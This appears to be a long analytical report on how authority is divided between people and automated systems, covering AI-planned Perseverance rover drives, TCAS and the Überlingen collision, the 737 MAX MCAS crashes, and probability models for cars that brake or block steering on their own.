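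JPL could not test all of the rewritten software on its full-scale replica of the rover, because engineers had removed some of the replica's wheel motors for durability tests. The project installed the software on Mars in August 2025 anyway, but kept the untested new features switched off. For months the rover had abilities it was not permitted to use. Bradshaw and colleagues might count this as under-reliance, but nobody yet knew whether the features worked reliably, and the team had a test in mind to find out.

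The team sometimes loosens a rule just when the rover's abilities fall. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its cameras often could not measure how far it had moved, and two drives stopped with faults. For the next drive, the planners turned off the rule that stops the rover after repeated failed measurements, and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They had limited the possible damage, so this was not necessarily over-trust, even though the rover had more freedom when it could measure its movement less reliably. The ground was firm, and the design specifications showed that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels through 20 metres without moving forward. Whether a machine has too much freedom depends on how much damage a failure would do, as well as on how often the machine fails.

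For more than two years after landing, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed in advance. Since 5 October 2023, onboard software has adjusted the timetable to suit current conditions and the time each activity actually takes. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe this change in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* and report that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. The level of automation therefore rose in scheduling as well as in steering, while engineers continued to plan each day's activities.

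### The December 2025 drives

Until December 2025, people chose the route for every Mars rover. They studied images and slope data and set *waypoints*, the fixed places where a rover starts a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives, on 8 and 10 December, JPL gave most of this work to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, which rover planners use.

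The engineers then checked the plan in two ways. They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands suited the rover's software and to look for hazards along the way. They also reviewed the route themselves. JPL describes the AI as using the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but according to Anthropic, Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras. Those pictures showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes the changes as minor, but this one depended on information that only the people had, and the simulation might not have revealed the need for it.

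The JPL team then sent the plan to Mars. Neither organisation names who approved the upload, but both say the engineers' checks came before it. In Miller's terms, Claude had approval authority over the route, since nothing would happen until people agreed.

The rover made the remaining decisions between waypoints, where its navigation software compared possible paths from moment to moment and chose among them. Nobody could have intervened in time, so this is closer to Miller's "inform" grade. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that let the planners replay the drive afterwards. It shows the paths the rover considered and helps explain why it took one over the others. This addresses the concern in the essay about capable machines that nobody understands, but only after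 the event.

Some press coverage missed these divisions. ScienceAlert ran the headline *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days*. Nobody steered the rover, but nobody on Earth steers a Mars rover in real time even when people plan its route. The new element was the AI model that drew the route, which people checked, altered and sent before the rover moved.

### Who answers for a rover

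Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can act as "problem holders", meaning that only people are responsible for consequences and only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. They do not argue for this in the essay, but cite an earlier book by David Woods, a co-author of the essay, and Erik Hollnagel. The claim resembles the view of Porter and colleagues that an AI system can have tasks but no duties.

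The December drives fit both parts of the claim. Claude's commands directed another machine, but they had no effect until JPL's team sent them, so people delegated the authority to drive. JPL manages the rover's operations for NASA and would have had to answer to NASA if the rover had become stuck. JPL is an organisation, so "people" in the essay's claim has to include institutions. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says who would have been liable for a damaged rover.

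JPL's responsibility stayed the same, although its staff had less influence on the route. In December, planners mostly checked Claude's work instead of setting every waypoint themselves. According to Anthropic, the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time. If reviewers come to accept such routes almost unchanged, JPL will be responsible for decisions that its engineers had little part in. The two demonstrations were closely watched, so they cannot show whether engineers would check routes as thoroughly once AI planning became routine.

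### The early rovers and the 2025 drives compared

| Question | Spirit and Opportunity | Perseverance, 8 and 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work did machines do? | People planned the routes. Onboard navigation assessed the ground for about 5% of the distance. | Claude planned the routes, with small changes by people. The rover chose its path between waypoints. |
| Who had final authority? | The ground team | The ground team |
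| How long did the rover run without human input? | One uploaded plan at a time | One uploaded plan at a time, which took two and a half hours on 10 December |
| Who answered for the rover? | JPL, to NASA | JPL, to NASA |

Automation rose most in planning, where an AI model took over work that people had always done. The ground team kept final authority, because it could still change or reject any plan before sending it and replace it afterwards.

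AI planning did not make the rover more autonomous either. Perseverance's longest one-day drive up to that point, 412 metres on 19 June 2025, followed a route that people had planned and was longer than either of Claude's drives. A different change could let the rover work alone for longer. The rover gradually loses track of its exact position as it drives, which limits how far one plan can take it. In February 2026 it compared its own pictures with a map made from orbit and corrected its estimate of its position by itself. Because the computer that does this has faulty memory, Maimone and colleagues require two runs to agree, normally to within 10 centimetres, before the rover may use the answer. They expect the method to allow drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan, though people on Earth would still have to send that plan.

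## Two aircraft systems: advice that must be obeyed and a small function that overpowered its pilots

A Mars rover works alone for hours, but under tight limits. Some airliner systems act for only seconds at a time, with two pilots at the controls, so they have little autonomy, but they can still have a lot of authority. The collision-avoidance system TCAS, in its standard form, doesn't move the controls, but pilots must follow its advice. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to do one small job in a rare flight condition, and in two crashes it pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer raise it.

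### What TCAS does and what the pilot does

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a last defence for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It is the kind of system that international documents call ACAS. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes how it works in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long until each one comes closest. At cruising height, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that moment. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

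The machine therefore detects the danger and chooses the response. The pilot switches off the autopilot and has five seconds to start the manoeuvre, while the other pilot monitors. A green band on the vertical speed indicator shows the rate to fly.

Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba places TCAS on row 4 of the 1978 scale in *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* (2018), a lecture whose title means "Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?" On that row, the human may ignore the computer's suggestion. This fits the equipment, since a pilot can physically ignore the advice, but it is misleading about what the pilot is permitted to do, because the other crew is relying on the same coordinated plan. According to the training objectives attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency to its member states, a crew that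 ignores the advice loses its own protection and restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's computer. The other aircraft is then worse protected than if the first had carried no TCAS.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

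That controller was working alone at two workstations because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual alarm for conflicts between aircraft. A faulty telephone line also made it hard to arrange a delayed Airbus's landing at another airport. By the time the controller noticed the conflict, it was too late to keep the required distance between the two aircraft.

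| Seconds before the collision | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | Hears "traffic, traffic" | Hears "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Captain orders the descent before the message ends | – |
| 36 | Finishes the message | Starts down just as TCAS announces "climb, climb" | Hears "descend, descend" and starts down within about two seconds |
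| 33 | – | Copilot: "It says climb." Captain: "He is guiding us down." | Descending |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
| 22 | – | Descending | Hears "increase descent" and complies |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's radio message | Does not react to the message | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | Occupied with the Airbus | Hears "increase climb" and keeps descending | Descending |

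The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, it would have passed well above the descending Boeing. Either instruction could have separated the aircraft, but the crews followed different ones.

The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advice only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both were descending at nearly the same rate, they stayed too close together in height for a reversal. Engineers changed the reversal logic in a later version, 7.1. Operators in Europe must now carry either that version or a system from the newer ACAS Xa family, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic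 management organisation.

The BFU could not determine why the Tupolev's captain chose the controller's instruction. The captain may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that the other aircraft would probably receive the opposite advice. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. Only a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight, whom the captain outranked, questioned the descent. The controller then repeated the order and wrongly said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was to the left. The BFU found the decision understandable from the captain's point of view, but listed the manoeuvre against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause of the accident.

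### What the rules said that night

Several documents gave conflicting guidance on what a pilot should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. Under ICAO's training objectives, in circulation since 1997, a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow the TCAS advisory. A technical annex warned against manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the advisory. But ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS only as an aid to pilots, and preserved their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

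The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. One passage prohibited any manoeuvre against the advice. Another described watching the airspace and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and a table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation to the crew. The BFU named these unclear and partly contradictory rules as one of the systemic causes of the accident.

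The rules also shifted responsibility without the controller's knowledge. Under ICAO's procedures, once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Read literally, the procedures ended the controller's responsibility for separating the two aircraft about 34 seconds before the collision, when the Boeing began its descent. The controller was still directing the Tupolev and knew nothing of either advisory. The investigators later recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically, because a radio report can come late or go unheard, as the Boeing's did.

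### How the advice came to outrank the controller

An earlier warning had come on 31 January 2001, when two wide-bodied airliners with TCAS nearly collided over Japan and people aboard were injured. The Japanese investigators asked ICAO to stress that pilots should follow TCAS advice over a controller's instruction. Their report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. In its letter of 30 August, ICAO asked states to review their national rules and airline manuals urgently, but the letter mostly pointed to provisions that already existed.

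On 1 October the BFU recommended a stricter rule, that pilots be required to follow an advisory whether a contrary instruction from the controller came before, during or after it. Under the revised text in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots "shall" follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre against it. By November 2007, EUROCONTROL (2007) was quoting ICAO's rule to pilots and controllers.

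The same duty is now part of British aviation law, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The pilot's first report is now enough to suspend the controller's responsibility for separation, even if the aircraft has not yet left its path. That responsibility returns only after the controller has acknowledged that the aircraft is back on, or returning to, its assigned path.

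A resolution advisory takes priority over the controller's instructions only while it is active, which in a typical encounter is well under a minute. Drozdowski reminded pilots in *ACAS Bulletin 22* that they must obey the controller until an advisory is issued, even if they have heard "traffic, traffic" or can see another aircraft on the display.

Pilots may disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over it. The international pilots' federation IFALPA calls such situations "extremely rare" in *Follow the TCAS RA*. The European regulator EASA found that some manuals could lead crews to think they might ignore an advisory because of what they saw out of the window. At night, though, a crew may be looking at a different aircraft from the one that triggered the advisory.

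The revised ICAO text also keeps the older sentence about "best judgement and full authority". The BFU had criticised that sentence for giving pilots a freedom that TCAS cannot accommodate. The bureau agreed in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better information than TCAS at that moment. Its argument depends on whether the pilot or TCAS is more likely to be right. Researchers have built a probability model of the same kind of comparison for cars.

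In a draft circular, the FAA, the US regulator, states that the system neither alters nor diminishes a crew's responsibility or authority. This is true of responsibility, and under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* the captain also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. It is only partly true of authority. The crew still has final authority over the aircraft, since only the pilots can move the controls, but it may no longer follow the controller's plan instead of the system's advice.

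Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett remarked in 2014 that procedures can turn a person into a mere actuator for low-level automation. An actuator is a part, such as a motor, that moves something on command. A pilot following an advisory comes close to being one, because the computer picks the direction and rate, and the procedure gives the pilot five seconds to comply. Without the rule requiring compliance, the same equipment would only give advice. The change in the rule made the pilot's role much narrower without changing the machine's level of automation.

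Pilots don't always carry out the advice correctly, however. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) reports a EUROCONTROL study of one year of advisories over central Europe, in which crews flew only 38% of them correctly and 34% of the aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction. In one incident, which Learmount reported from EUROCONTROL's account, a Boeing 767 pilot ignored a TCAS instruction to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while an Airbus climbed on the advice of its own TCAS. They missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. A rule can settle which instruction should prevail, but crews under pressure may still follow the other one or manoeuvre the wrong way by mistake.

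### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

One response to this is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre instead of the pilot. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, TCAS normally has no connection to the autopilot, except in an Airbus version. On other aircraft, guidance from the airlines' association IATA requires the crew to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory by hand. In the Airbus version, the autopilot starts the climb or descent within three to five seconds, with a gentle acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. When the advisory ends, the same system guides the aircraft back to its selected altitude. Europe's ATM Master Plan, which sets out improvements to air traffic management, includes such a connection to make responses more accurate, with a display that helps the crew monitor the manoeuvre.

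The level of automation rises here because the machine now carries out the manoeuvre as well as choosing it. The advisory still takes precedence over the controller's instructions unless following it would endanger the aircraft, and the captain is still responsible for the aircraft. After Überlingen, by contrast, ICAO changed which instruction took precedence, but pilots continued to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

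Inagaki also describes an imagined "Advanced TCAS" on row 5, in which the system proposes a climb and starts it when the pilot presses an "OK" button. In the Airbus version, if the autopilot is on, the manoeuvre begins unless the pilots intervene, which is closer to override than to approval among Miller's grades of authority. Asking for approval would use some of the few seconds available, and pilots may refuse only in rare cases.

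Automatic flying would probably reduce the number of manoeuvres in the wrong direction, but it might not have prevented the collision at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to obey the controller in the same second that TCAS announced "climb". With that control off, the autopilot could not have flown the climb, and the captain would have faced the same choice.

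### MCAS: a narrow function with a large effect

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the wing flaps were retracted, the autopilot was off, and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep. Most flights would never have needed it. It did not set the route, height or speed, and it did only a tiny part of the work of flying.

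In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it needed two signals to start, a steep angle and a high load on the aircraft. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds, dropped the load requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full nose-down travel. The safety assessment that Boeing had submitted to the FAA still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees.

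The limit also applied to each command, not to the total. A command could last about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the measured angle was still too steep. Two full commands in a row could take the stabiliser close to its physical limit.

The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly, and the company kept the design. An alert that should have shown when the two sensors' readings differed did not work on about 80% of the aircraft delivered. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

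The remaining protection was the pilot's reaction. US certification guidance assumed that a crew would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. A US House transportation committee inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots, in a simulator in 2012, had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had considered the result catastrophic. A fault should be classified as more severe if trained pilots need ten seconds to respond instead of four. The four-second assumption therefore supported the decision to rely on one sensor.

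On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots raised it again more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the same function activated on a false reading aboard Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Strong and silent

In 2024, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety and human error, used these crashes to describe automation that is "strong", "silent" and difficult to direct. Automation is "strong" when someone has delegated a great deal of authority to it. Boeing's designers gave MCAS that authority, and the pilots had no part in the decision. Automation is "silent" when the people supervising it cannot easily tell what it is doing, what it will do next or why. It is difficult to direct when its supervisors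 have no smooth way to change its behaviour short of taking over by hand.

Dekker and Woods trace the danger to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation its inputs describe but cannot detect that the real situation is different. MCAS responded as designed to inputs indicating that the aircraft's nose was too high, when the aircraft was actually flying normally. Some people therefore claimed that the automation had not failed. Dekker and Woods reply that this claim defines the automation too narrowly, as the software alone, and leaves out the sensor, the missing alert and the pilots' means of stopping it.

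"Strong" combines two things that this report keeps apart: permission to act and physical power. MCAS could act without asking and could start again after a pilot had countered it. Aviation engineers call physical power *control authority*, meaning how much a control can change the aircraft's motion. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator that pilots move with the control column, so at a large enough angle it overpowers the elevator. A system can have either permission or power without the other. The software that brakes a wheel to prevent a skid may act without asking, but only within a small range, whereas a powerful autopilot may need a pilot to engage it. Boeing increased both MCAS's physical power and its freedom to act when it enlarged each command and removed one of the conditions for starting.

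Dekker and Woods also call this a general risk that is out of control, citing failures in stock trading and medical devices. Two crashes and a list of other accidents can show that the pattern recurs, but not how often strong and silent systems fail compared with how often they work. Their case for design changes does not depend on that rate, because standard methods for checking one sensor against another already existed and the consequences of leaving them out were very severe.

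### Whether the pilots had the final say

Boeing and others have replied that the pilots could always stop MCAS. Two switches between the seats cut the electric power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. Pilots trained for a "runaway stabiliser", a fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser, and the procedure ended with using those switches. Pilots could then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. On paper, the crew had final authority because they could shut off MCAS and it could not turn itself back on.

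The switches worked for a different crew, who met the same fault on the same aircraft the night before the Lion Air crash and landed safely in Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit could watch the instruments while the others flew.

The crew of Flight 610 had the same switches but never used them. They did not know that MCAS existed. A runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, then started moving again. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and height displays disagree. The pilots could act against MCAS only by recognising its effects as a fault they already knew, and they had little time to do so.

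After that crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the fault and the procedure. The Ethiopian crew therefore had more information, and they switched off the electric power after the second activation. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying fast. The pilots could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. Less than three minutes later they restored the power, apparently to get help from the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

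The crew had also left the engines at take-off power, and the resulting speed made the wheel harder to turn. Commenting on Ethiopia's final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but added that a crew that managed the event properly under the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. Some crews probably could have, but the procedure required them to identify the fault, control their speed and cut the power within a short time, with several misleading warnings active. The captain was responsible for the flight but had lost the means to control it, a double bind that other researchers have studied in simulations.

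The pilots' final authority was therefore usable only for a while, although no rule or switch had changed. In the first seconds, a crew that understood what was happening could stop MCAS with little difficulty. After several commands at high speed, the switch could still stop MCAS but could no longer undo its effects. Miller's warning about the override grade, that a supervisor may be unable to step in soon enough, applies here almost exactly. To judge whether a person has usable final authority, a designer has to ask how long the person will need to notice and understand the fault, and whether the override will still restore control at that point.

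Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing had changed the software and the training. MCAS still does the same job, but it now compares both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column, so a crew can keep the nose up even before working out what is wrong. The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft, and pilots have to practise the fault in a simulator.

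## When a car may overrule its driver

Many designers of automated systems hold that the human must have final authority over the automation, usually because a person who is responsible for safety should also be able to decide what happens. The MCAS crashes support this principle, because the pilots needed final authority that they could still use. The principle is harder to defend for cars, because most drivers get no further training once they have a licence, they look away from the road, and they sometimes notice a danger too late to act.

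In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to analyze driving and conclude that a car sometimes has to take authority from its driver without asking. A driver may not see that the car ahead is braking, may misread what it is doing, or may understand the situation but not have time to react. They also think that if nobody could have reacted in time, it is unwise to blame the driver just because the design gave the driver full authority.

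A driver may fail to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, or may be about to change lane into the path of a faster car. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) argues that the difference matters because letting a machine act when a human cannot raises no serious concern, but letting it stop a human from doing what they want is controversial.

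### A driver who does not brake

The car's computer first checks the traffic. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself.

The computer can be wrong on either check. Inagaki and Sheridan write U for a situation that is unsafe and "U", in quotation marks, for the computer's judgement that it is unsafe. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it detects a driver who is taking no action. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the right action after a warning.

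A warning prevents a crash only if the computer recognises the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and gets a response from the driver in time. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

P(a warning prevents the crash) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking does not need the driver's response, so the last factor drops out:

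P(automatic braking prevents the crash) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds in time, so automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning from the same computer. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of drivers who are not braking, and that 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning then prevents about 66% of the crashes (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7), and automatic braking prevents about 94% (0.95 × 0.99).

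The computer will also detect dangers that do not exist. If S stands for a safe situation, the probability of a needless intervention while the driver is not braking is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). With a false-danger rate of 1%, this is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99% of such moments, whether the car warns or brakes. A needless warning is annoying, and repeated ones make drivers distrust the system, which would lower P(IA|warning), but needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

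The computer might also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. This should be rare, because a car's electronics register the brake pedal. If it did happen, the car would only stop slightly harder than the driver expected.

### When automatic braking is worth its mistakes

Inagaki and Sheridan call needless braking more serious than a needless warning but put no price on the difference. Their formulas allow one. Let p be the share of dangerous moments among all the moments when the driver is not braking, and assume that each danger ends in a crash unless the car helps. Let C be the cost of a crash, B the cost of a needless braking and W the cost of a needless warning. Automatic braking is the better choice when the extra crashes it prevents are worth more than the extra cost of its mistakes:

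p × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning)) × C > (1 − p) × P("U"|S) × (B − W)

The factor P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing gives the cost ratio at which braking pays:

C / (B − W) > [(1 − p) / p] × P("U"|S) / [P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning))]

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 moments in which the driver is not braking are dangerous. With the illustrative numbers, automatic braking prevents about 94 crashes and a warning about 66, a difference of 28. Each system also intervenes needlessly about 989 times. Automatic braking is therefore better if a crash does more than about 35 times as much harm as needless braking adds compared with a needless warning. This is almost certainly true on an empty road. In dense traffic, needless braking can cause crashes. If it did so one time in 35, and those crashes were as bad as the ones the system prevents, the advantage would disappear.

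The result depends heavily on how rare danger is. If only one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, the ratio rises from 35 to about 3,500. Cutting the false-danger rate to a tenth also cuts the ratio to a tenth. One way to lower that rate is to let the computer watch for longer before it acts. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, because a driver needs time to hear the warning, understand it and move a foot. If every driver responded to every warning in time, automatic braking would prevent no extra crashes and would never be justified.

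### A driver about to change lane

In the lane-change case, the computer works in the opposite order, first inferring that the driver means to change lanes and then checking whether the next lane is safe. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a simulator experiment in which people driving a large truck began looking at the side mirror much more often about ten seconds before they changed lanes. This increase is an early but uncertain sign, since drivers also check their mirrors without meaning to change lanes.

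The car can then respond in three ways:

- **Warning:** the car tells the driver not to change lane.
- **Soft protection:** the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can push through by using more force.
- **Hard protection:** the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

Under both soft and hard protection, the computer detects the driver's intention, checks the lane and resists the steering. The only difference is that the driver has final authority under soft protection and the car has it under hard protection.

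Whether protection is soft or hard depends on how much force the driver needs to override it, as well as on whether the system permits an override. One simulator design raised the friction in the steering from 1 to 9.6 newton metres and still let drivers overcome it. Resistance that one driver can overcome could be hard protection for someone with weaker arms.

The ten-level scale does not distinguish soft protection from hard protection. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, use a version with an extra level, 6.5, at which the computer acts as soon as it has told the human what it is about to do. They say that soft protection takes part of the driver's steering authority and hard protection takes all of it, yet they place both at level 6.5. The level would rise to 7 if the car gave no warning, but it does not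 rise when the driver loses the power to refuse.

The formulas for preventing a crash follow the same pattern as before. Here A means that the driver is about to act, and BO that the driver breaks off the lane change:

P(a warning prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

P(soft protection prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

P(hard protection prevents the crash) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

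By these formulas, hard protection does at least as well as soft protection or a warning. Soft protection beats a warning only if drivers yield to a stiff steering wheel more often than to a spoken warning. A later simulator experiment on cars hidden in the driver's blind spot fits the formulas. Hard protection avoided more collisions than either a warning or soft protection, which did about equally well.

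All three also interfere equally often with a safe lane change, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). A driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push through mistaken soft protection, but mistaken hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan count this as a missed lane change. The harm could be much greater if the driver was steering around something lying in the road, so the harm from taking away final authority depends on why the driver wanted to turn.

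The false-danger rate is hard to lower here. Inagaki and Sheridan expect engineers to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and they point out that no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

The computer may also intervene when the driver has no plan to move. A needless warning would annoy the driver, but needless protection might go unnoticed, because the driver feels the resistance only when turning the wheel. Protection has this advantage only if it is silent, but silent protection is more likely to startle a driver who does turn the wheel.

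### What drivers accepted in the simulator

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested warnings and interventions on ten students aged 21 to 24 who drove regularly. The students drove a moving simulator at about 80 km/h around a two-lane motorway loop while doing mental arithmetic meant to dull their awareness of the traffic. Everyone first drove without help. Half then drove with voice warnings and later with interventions, while the other half did so in the opposite order.

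In the lane-change scenario, the driver's lane was closed ahead and a faster car was approaching in the blind spot. The intervention, hard protection, cancelled the driver's steering. In the braking scenario, a fast car cut in from the other lane and braked sharply behind a slower one. The intervention was automatic braking. Each scenario had two such encounters. The table shows how many of the ten drivers crashed.

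| Encounter | No help | Voice warning | Intervention by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, first | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Lane change, second | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Braking, first | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking, second | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of help clearly reduced lane-change crashes. In the braking scenario, only automatic braking did significantly better than no help. The drivers rated each system's effectiveness and acceptability on a ten-point scale. They accepted automatic braking as readily as the warning. They rated blocked steering and a warning equally effective, but found blocked steering significantly less acceptable (p = 0.018).

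Under the model, hard protection should never fail when the computer makes no errors. Yet the lane-change encounters led to three crashes in 20 with blocked steering and one in 20 with a warning. The numbers are too small to show that warnings are better, and Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three crashes. But Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the car always carries out its protection properly once the computer decides on it, and these crashes suggest that something outside the formulas can go wrong.

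To explain the ratings, Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people may accept a machine that does what they could not do or failed to do, and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Surprise is another possible explanation. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared the same three conditions and found that drivers accepted the system's interventions as long as they could not be taken by surprise. A driver can see why the brakes have come on behind a car that has just cut in, but not why the wheel won't turn when the other car is in the blind spot. Blocked steering therefore stopped drivers from doing what they wanted without a visible reason, and these ratings can't show which of the two they disliked. An experiment could separate the explanations by telling some drivers about the hidden car as the system blocked their steering.

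Soft protection was one response to the poor ratings. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared it with warnings and found both effective, though warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe. Itoh reports results for four traffic situations with ten drives each. Overall, there were 18 crashes without help, four with warnings and two with soft protection. In the worst situation, all ten drives ended in a crash without help, four with a warning and none with soft protection. In another, seven drives ended in a crash without help, none with a warning and one with soft protection.

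Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed despite the stiff wheel had misunderstood the resistance. One of the two cars behind was hidden, and the driver may have thought the wheel was resisting because of the visible one. The weakness of leaving the driver with final authority is that a correct intervention fails if the driver overrules it for a mistaken reason. Drivers still sometimes prefer soft protection to hard protection, according to Inagaki's *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour of the Driver* (2011).

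### The assumptions behind the argument

The formulas multiply probabilities because Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently. This is plausible for braking, where one sensor watches the road and another the pedal. It is less plausible for lane changes if darkness or glare affects both the cameras watching the driver and those watching the next lane. Linked errors would make little difference to how many crashes the computer prevents. If each check is right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when their errors are independent, and between 80% and 90% of the time however the errors are linked. Linked errors matter much more for false interventions that require two errors at once. Suppose the computer wrongly infers a lane change 10% of the time and wrongly sees danger 1% of the time. Independent errors would coincide in 0.1% of cases, but linked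 errors could coincide in up to 1%. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this double error as negligible, which holds only if the errors are independent.

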